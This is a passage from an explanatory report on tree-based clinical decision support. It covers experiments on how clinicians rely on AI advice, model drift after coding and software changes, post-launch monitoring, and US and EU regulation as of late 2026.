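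Clinicians may not notice wrong advice even when they see the consequences. A Russian news report by Хусаинов (2026), *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении*, describes two online experiments that Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran with a total of 223 doctors. The doctors used a drug of unknown effectiveness to treat fictional patients with a rare disease. Before each decision, an AI system classified the patient as more or less likely to respond. Afterwards, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered.

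The doctors could have discovered from these results that the classification was wrong, but many kept following it. In one experiment, they did not recognize that the drug had no effect. They had learned each patient's outcome immediately, whereas a hospital doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the patient later went to another hospital. Doctors on real wards would probably learn even less about a forest's errors from patient outcomes.

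### The 2026 sepsis treatment experiment

The most informative of these experiments let physicians do more than accept or reject the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 228 US critical care physicians chose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The advice came from a neural network that finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' care, compares death rates under 12 possible treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate.

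On stored records of 6,928 patients, the recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in some groups of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. One likely reason is that 100 neighbors divided among 12 treatments leave only about eight per treatment. Confounding by indication may also have distorted the comparison of death rates.

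The team then selected six complex cases, for which the advice was often poor. Five sepsis experts, who did not see the advice, rated each of the 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating. The team randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice, and hid the advice for one of the four to six cases that the physician judged.

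| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation made far better decisions than they would have by always following it. They also did better than those who saw options to avoid, and chance would not easily explain that difference. None of the three groups given advice differed significantly from physicians without advice, so the experiment does not prove that any form of advice helped.

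The result for a single recommendation is surprising because the researchers had expected several options to leave doctors more freedom to think. Doctors who saw several options complained about conflicting suggestions, and many who saw options to avoid said they wanted to know what to do instead.

Physicians' treatment choices show both over-reliance on the model's advice and useful correction of it. In 8.0% of cases, physicians without advice chose the treatment that the model would have recommended, while those who saw the recommendation chose it in 26.8%. The increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But physicians given poor advice also tended to choose a neighboring treatment, for example by accepting the recommended amount of fluid and changing the vasopressor. Such treatments were optimal much more often than those further from the advice.

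Sivaraman and colleagues call this adapting the advice, and the HIV physicians did much the same. A hospital that records only "followed" or "not followed" would miss these adaptations. Adapting advice requires intermediate options. If the software recommends either a rehabilitation ward or home, a doctor has little room to adapt unless the hospital also offers something like home visits by a physiotherapist.

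The study used written cases, experts' ratings instead of survival, and volunteers who mostly worked at academic hospitals. The effect of showing one clear recommendation may well carry over to a random forest, which can present its output in the same way. The 56.3% figure will not carry over, because it depends on the study's cases and the quality of the advice it tested.

### Hiding doubtful predictions

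If clinicians find it hard to recognize bad advice, the software could hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with boosted trees and the records of emergency patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. The two tasks were to predict at triage who would die or enter intensive care, and at discharge who would return within 30 days.

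A second model, the auditor, estimated which predictions were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the software hid those. The team tried three auditors. One was a logistic regression, and the other two used pruned decision trees. The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but a set of rules determined when a simulated clinician would change one:

1. The clinician considers a prediction only if it indicates a worse outcome than the clinician expected.
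2. The clinician always accepts such a prediction if the patient is elderly, takes many drugs, has at least five chronic conditions or has a severe complaint.
3. For other patients, the clinician accepts it 20% of the time.

The table gives the AUC for each arrangement.

| Task | Trees alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians see all predictions | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
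| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Return, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Return, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At triage, the trees were better than the clinicians, and hiding predictions removed most of the benefit of the advice. Hiding predictions prevented most of the damage from the advice for returns, where the clinicians were better. The combination with hidden predictions beat both the trees and the clinicians only for returns at Vanderbilt. In Boston, the clinicians would have done better without the software.

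A hospital therefore needs to know whether its clinicians or its model is more accurate before it decides to hide anything. The results for returns need particular caution. About half of the patients were counted as returning within 30 days, and the clinicians' decisions to admit or discharge predicted these returns very well. Both the return rate and the clinicians' accuracy seem too high for ordinary emergency patients, so the team's definition of a return may have favored the clinicians.

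This is the only recent experiment that used tree models, but it had no human participants. Its first rule also conflicts with experience at the TriageGO hospitals, where the largest change after the launch was towards less urgent levels. Brown and colleagues warn that when some predictions are hidden, people may ignore a system that often shows no prediction, or come to trust every prediction that still appears. In the second case, if the auditor became outdated, they would trust errors that it should have hidden.

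### Do explanations improve reliance?

The screen can show how far to trust a doubtful prediction instead of hiding it. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study that gave 272 participants information about an AI system's performance in one of five ways. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when it was confident but wrong.

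The invented tree with three leaves shows why overall accuracy can be unhelpful. It matches the doctors' decisions for 82 of 100 patients, but for only 11 of the 20 who need help and prefer home. A doctor who reads "82% accurate" next to advice for one of these 20 will trust it too much. A much better warning would be "This advice matched 11 of 20 decisions for similar patients." A real system should take such counts from large enough groups of held-out patients. A forest has no single leaf for each patient, but it can find similar patients by how often they reach the same leaves.

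Wang's participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. Wang concludes that people learn when to trust a system more through experience than through explanation. The Spanish experiments suggest that experience alone is not enough, since those doctors saw many outcomes and still followed wrong advice. The results may differ because Wang's participants received a summary of past performance, while the doctors had to work it out for themselves. The abstract does not say that Wang's participants were clinicians or that the system was a tree model, so a hospital should test the method on its own staff.

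The TriageGO study cannot show whether the tool's explanations helped, because nurses received the recommendation and the explanation together. An explanation can help a nurse notice a mistyped blood pressure, but a list of plausible reasons may also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

### Does a readable tree lead to better decisions?

Developers often argue that clinicians can check a single short tree and will therefore rely on it more wisely. None of the studies above tested this by giving clinicians a readable tree and a forest for the same patients and comparing their decisions.

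Doctors can catch some errors by reading a decision tree's rules. If a nurse has entered 06, the code for walking alone, for a patient who needs help to walk, a doctor who sees "walks alone → home" can spot the mistake at the bedside. The doctor can also see that the tree leaves out stairs and whether the patient lives alone, but might assume that a forest of 500 trees uses those facts.

Rules that are easy to read may still go unread or be used badly. Senior officials in Arkansas did not understand the state's flowchart-like home care system, and nurses differ in how they apply the written rules of the Emergency Severity Index. The French breast cancer teams followed the guideline more often once they had a decision tree based on it, but the tree's readability may not have been the reason.

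The pneumonia project is better evidence that readable models help developers, who were able to find the dangerous asthma pattern before any doctor used the model because they could read it. They had time to examine every part, while a doctor on a ward round has perhaps a minute for each patient.

A readable tree also has to make up for any loss of accuracy. Suppose a forest gives the right advice for 80 of 100 patients and a short tree for 76, and clinicians accept 90% of the right advice from either. With the forest, they accept 72 right recommendations, and if they correct a fifth of its 20 errors, they make 76 right decisions. With the tree, they accept about 68 right recommendations and have to correct almost eight of its 24 errors to reach the same total. Readability would have to raise the share of errors they correct from 20% to about 32%. If the tree is as accurate as the forest,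 as in the low back pain project, any increase in that share leads to more right decisions.

A hospital could test whether clinicians correct a model's errors more often when they see a tree's path or a forest's recommendation. The test would use past cases for which a panel has agreed on the correct treatment. Clinicians would decide alone, then see one of the two and decide again. Detecting a rise from 20% to 32% in the share of errors corrected would take roughly 210 wrong recommendations per group, and more if each clinician judges several. A model that is right 80% of the time would need more than 1,000 cases per group to make that many errors. Researchers can add errors to shorten the test, but frequent wrong advice may make clinicians more suspicious than they would be on the ward.

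## Keeping the system correct after launch

After launch, the trees in a forest stay the same until somebody retrains them, but almost everything around them can change.

| What changes | Example | Effect on an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Code set | The US revises its diagnosis codes every October 1 | An input becomes zero or covers different patients |
| Coding incentives | An insurer pays more for a diagnosis | Milder cases get the code, so it signals less risk |
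| Record software | A new system gives heart rate a new identifier | An input is blank for everyone |
| Patients | The hospital takes over a clinic | The outcome becomes more or less common |
| Treatments | A new drug prevents complications | Predicted risks are too high |
| The advice itself | Doctors send flagged patients to a rehabilitation ward | Fewer flagged patients return, so the flags look wrong |

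A change in incentives is hard to notice because the diagnosis code remains valid. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with a heart failure code return to hospital. An insurer then raises the payment for that code, and coders add it for 50 milder cases, of whom 5 return. The return rate among coded patients falls from 30% to 23% (35 of 150), although nobody's health has changed.

### The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10

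In ICD-9, a stroke caused by a clot that traveled to a brain artery had one code, 434.11. ICD-10-CM has more than a dozen codes for it, which distinguish the artery and the side. Suppose a program sets "stroke code present" to 1 only when it finds 434.11. After US hospitals changed to ICD-10-CM on October 1, 2015, the program would not find that code in any new record, so it would give every new patient a 0. It would report no error, because 0 is a valid value.

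In the invented tree with four leaves, patients who walk alone have a predicted 30% chance of rehabilitation if they have a stroke code and 5% if they don't. If every value in the stroke column becomes zero, the prediction is 5% for all of them. A physiotherapist who assesses everyone above 20% would no longer see any of these patients.

In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the switch from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in the insurance claims of more than 18 million Americans. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one equivalent. The transition was abrupt, with 99.8% of diagnoses in October 2015 already using the new codes.

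Grouping the codes reduces the problem but does not remove it. Clinical Classifications Software covers both versions, yet 46 of the 282 categories that Ellis and colleagues compared rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch, and three more had no cases afterwards. In a different scheme, which the government uses to adjust payments to insurers, recorded heart attacks rose by 132% because the scheme now included a type it had previously left out. Recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92%, largely because ICD-10-CM has single codes that link diabetes to other conditions. Neither disease showed a large jump in Clinical Classifications Software, so a developer has to check the particular scheme and category.

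Some groupings of diagnosis codes still work well after a change of code set. *Risk adjustment performance of Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidities in ICD-9 and ICD-10* tested two standard lists of long-term illnesses on Canadian hospital records. The lists predicted deaths about equally well with ICD-9 or ICD-10 codes.

### How much accuracy models lost

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, rebuilt two commercial sepsis models from their published lists of inputs, using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. The table gives the AUC for two versions of the model with more inputs, a neural network and a logistic regression, neither of which is a tree model.

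| | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without them | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression with diagnosis codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without them | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The codes covered nine conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure. They added almost nothing to the neural network's accuracy in the first period, but by the last period the network that used them was hardly better than chance. Removing them made little difference to the logistic regression, so a change of codes can harm one model much more than another.

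All four versions also lost accuracy for a reason unrelated to ICD. Doctors had begun taking fewer samples for infection tests early in a patient's stay. The label counted sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and such a sample, so the average recorded start of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. The models were therefore predicting a somewhat different event. These results come from replicas that nobody retrained, so they do not measure how the commercial products performed.

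Evidence on random forests comes from an earlier change at the same hospital, which replaced its intensive care record software in 2008. The identifier for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) found that the AUC of a forest predicting death fell by as much as 0.29. Most of the models in the study did not recover quickly even when retrained every year on all earlier records, because those records still had the old identifiers. When clinical experts combined 181 measurements into 68 concepts, so that both heart rate identifiers filled the same column, the largest fall was 0.06.

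A model can also lose accuracy on its first day of live use if the live system extracts data differently. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and Li (2021) followed a hospital's infection-risk model, which may not be based on trees. Its AUC in live use was slightly below the 0.778 it had reached on stored records from the previous year. Most of the gap came from changes in how the software obtained and processed the data, and little from changes in patients and care.

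### When the advice prevents the outcome

Suppose 100 patients a year have had a stroke, live alone and need help to walk, and 20 of them would return to the hospital within 14 days if they went straight home. The forest learns this from records made before its launch and flags all such patients. Doctors send them to the rehabilitation ward, which lowers the risk to 8%, so next year's records show only 8 returns.

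A forest retrained on only those records predicts a risk of 8%, below the hospital's threshold of 10%, so the software stops flagging these patients. Doctors who rely on it send them home, and 20 return. Asthma looked harmless in the pneumonia records for the same reason, except that here the model's own advice created the pattern.

If doctors follow the advice for a share *q* of these patients, the new records show a risk of

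20% − 12% × *q*

If clinicians follow the advice for half of the flagged patients (*q* = 50%), the recorded risk is 14% and the retrained forest still flags these patients. If *q* exceeds 83%, the recorded risk falls below 10% and the retrained forest no longer flags them. Retraining is therefore most dangerous where clinicians follow good advice most often.

A model that imitates decisions has a similar problem. The invented tree recommends home for patients who need help and prefer home, because 11 of 20 went home. If doctors accept this advice every time, all 20 such patients in the next data set go home. Retraining on that data raises the tree's probability of home from 55% to 100%, although nobody has learned anything new about these patients.

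To make retraining possible, the hospital should store every prediction with the model version, the inputs as the model received them, the advice, whether anyone saw it, and the treatment that followed. The developer can then include the treatment as an input and estimate each patient's risk if sent home. This works only if some similar patients are still sent home and the record includes the reasons for the treatment decisions.

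If nearly everyone follows the advice, the hospital can hide the advice for a random share of patients, as the sepsis trial in Malmö did. If the software flags 121 of every 1,000 patients and hides one flag in ten, the hospital would need more than 8,000 patients to collect 100 hidden flags. It would also need approval from an ethics committee, and hiding advice is hard to defend once good evidence shows that it helps patients.

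### A monitoring routine

Audits of codes and tests before launch cannot detect later changes, so the hospital has to keep measuring. The thresholds below are examples for a hospital that runs the forest on 1,000 patients a month, flags 121 of them and sees 30 return. A real hospital should set its own from the normal variation during its silent run.

| Signal | Check | Example threshold | Who acts first |
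|---|---|---|---|
| Input frequencies | Weekly | An input normally present in at least 10 patients a week is present in none, or a monthly share moves by more than three standard errors | Data engineer |
| Missing rates | Weekly | The share of blanks for an input rises by 5 percentage points | Data engineer, then the ward manager |
| Alert rate | Monthly | Fewer than 9% or more than 15% of patients flagged | Developer |
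| Calibration | Quarterly | Observed returns divided by predicted returns is below 0.75 or above 1.25 | Developer and lead clinician |
| Overrides | Monthly | The share of flags that doctors reject moves by 12 points, or five rejections cite a wrong input | Lead clinician |
| Sites and patient groups | Yearly | Sensitivity differs by more than 15 points, with at least 50 cases in each group | Safety committee |

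Monitoring input frequencies gives the earliest warning because it doesn't require outcomes. In October 2015, a weekly count would have shown within days that a stroke code had disappeared from the data. A calibration check would have taken at least two weeks to get the first patients' outcomes, and much longer to get enough of them to be reliable. With only 30 expected returns a month, the ratio of observed to predicted returns can range from about 0.7 to 1.4 by chance alone.

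Monitoring many inputs also produces false alarms. With 578 inputs, as in the Computational Barthel Index Tool, one or two would cross a limit of three standard errors by chance each month. The data engineer should start with the inputs that can change a recommendation.

The developer should check calibration separately for patients whose doctors saw a flag. If the forest predicts a 20% risk for them and only 8% return, good care on the ward may explain the gap. The same gap among patients whose doctors saw no flag would suggest a fault in the model or its data.

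Doctors who reject the advice should be able to choose a reason from a short list, such as "an input is wrong", "the patient prefers another option", "no bed" or "other clinical information". The lead clinician reports wrong inputs to the data engineer and bed shortages to the hospital's managers, since retraining the model would fix neither. A sudden fall in rejections also needs attention, because doctors may have stopped checking the advice.

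Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on AI oversight in health care, describes a Medicare pilot in Texas in which AI software approved 62% of requests for treatment. After clinicians reviewed the requests, the approval rate was 84%. The software decides on coverage instead of advising clinicians, but a hospital can use its records to compare its system's advice with final decisions in the same way.

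### When to repair, retrain, suspend or retire

If a code or identifier has changed but the patients have not, the data engineer should correct the conversion and rerun the test patients. Retraining without this correction would leave the same measurement split between an old column and a new one, as in Nestor and colleagues' forest. US teams can schedule this check before October 1 each year.

If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, the developer can recalibrate it on data from recent local patients. Retraining makes sense when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, for example after a new treatment arrives. The retrained model has to go through the same tests as the old one, including a silent run.

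Old records are less useful for retraining after diagnosis codes change. *Development and Population-Based Prognostic Utility Assessment of an ICD-10-CM-Based Prediction Model* presents a 2026 logistic regression for detecting weak heart function. Its developers converted their diagnoses from 2009 and 2010 to ICD-10-CM, and they acknowledge that a model trained directly on the newer codes would probably be more accurate.

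The lead clinician should suspend the system immediately if it may be giving harmful advice and nobody can quickly find the cause, or if an input near the top of the tree has failed. The clinician needs the authority to do this without waiting for a committee. The screen should then display "no prediction available", and staff need a written procedure for working without the software.

The safety committee should retire a model when its net benefit stays below that of flagging nobody or everybody, when nobody can maintain it, or when few clinicians still need its advice, as happened with HIV-TRePS.

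### When the FDA regulates the software

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption, which Congress passed in December 2016, has four conditions:

1. The software does not analyze medical images or signals from tests and monitoring devices.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
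4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated January 29, replaced one issued on January 6. Software that fails any condition can be a medical device. Retraining it may then require a new FDA review, unless the agency has already approved a plan for such changes.

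Earlier FDA guidance exempted software from device rules only if it offered a list of options. Under a 2026 change, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will not enforce those rules against software that recommends a single treatment, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers urgency under the fourth condition, because a clinician with little time may be unable to review the basis for the advice. The agency has not defined "time-critical", but a sepsis alert is more likely to count than advice about rehabilitation a day before discharge. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also considers how automated the software is.

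### A tree and a forest under independent review

The fourth condition depends on what the clinician can review, whatever the type of model. A short tree has a clear advantage because the screen can show the doctor the complete path to check, such as "needs help to walk → does not prefer home → rehabilitation".

The path alone is not a sufficient explanation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling include the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Without that description, a doctor who reads "26 of 30 similar patients went to rehabilitation" might mistake earlier doctors' choices for evidence that rehabilitation worked.

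The developer of a random forest can provide the same description and add Shapley values or the results of similar past patients, but neither shows the doctor every step that led to the recommendation. The FDA could reasonably accept such a summary for one forest and reject it for another, so a developer should ask the agency before launch.

A forest is therefore harder to defend than a short tree, but the result also depends on how much time the clinician has. A readable tree could fail if a nurse has to act on it within seconds, and a well-documented forest could pass if the doctor has a day to examine the patient and the evidence.

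### US disclosure rules end on December 28

Separate US rules apply to certified health record software. ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023) dates the current decision support requirements from January 1, 2025. Developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a learned tree or a forest, must give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built and paid for it, how they validated it and how they will monitor it. These facts also include unsuitable uses of the tool and descriptions of the training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

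In October 2026, ONC published a new rule that removes both the list of facts and a duty to manage the risks of these tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. As of early December, the old requirements are still in force.

Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC considered the requirements costly and found that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. Most public comments opposed removing the requirements, and some commenters pointed out that hospitals' purchasing and safety teams were the main readers. From December 28, a hospital that wants this information should require it in the purchase contract and again with every update. It also has to monitor the tool or make the supplier do so.

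### EU rules for medical devices and AI

In the EU, software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is generally a medical device, even if a clinician can independently review its advice. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs to class IIa or higher. The class rises if a wrong decision could lead to surgery, serious harm or death. An independent body must assess the product before the manufacturer can sell it, although some older products have transition periods.

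The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Listed high-risk uses, which include emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public health services |
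| August 2, 2028 | AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need independent assessment |

As of December 2026, hospitals and developers in the EU have to follow the medical device rules, but the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply. By October, only one of the technical standards for meeting those requirements had appeared, covering quality management.

The AI Act treats learned trees and random forests alike, because both derive their rules from data. A tree that experts wrote entirely by hand generally falls outside the Act, though it can still be a medical device. For high-risk systems that keep learning after launch, the Act requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

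These dates may matter less for medical devices if the law changes again. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that a European Parliament committee has backed most of the wider reform, but that vote does not change the rules in force.
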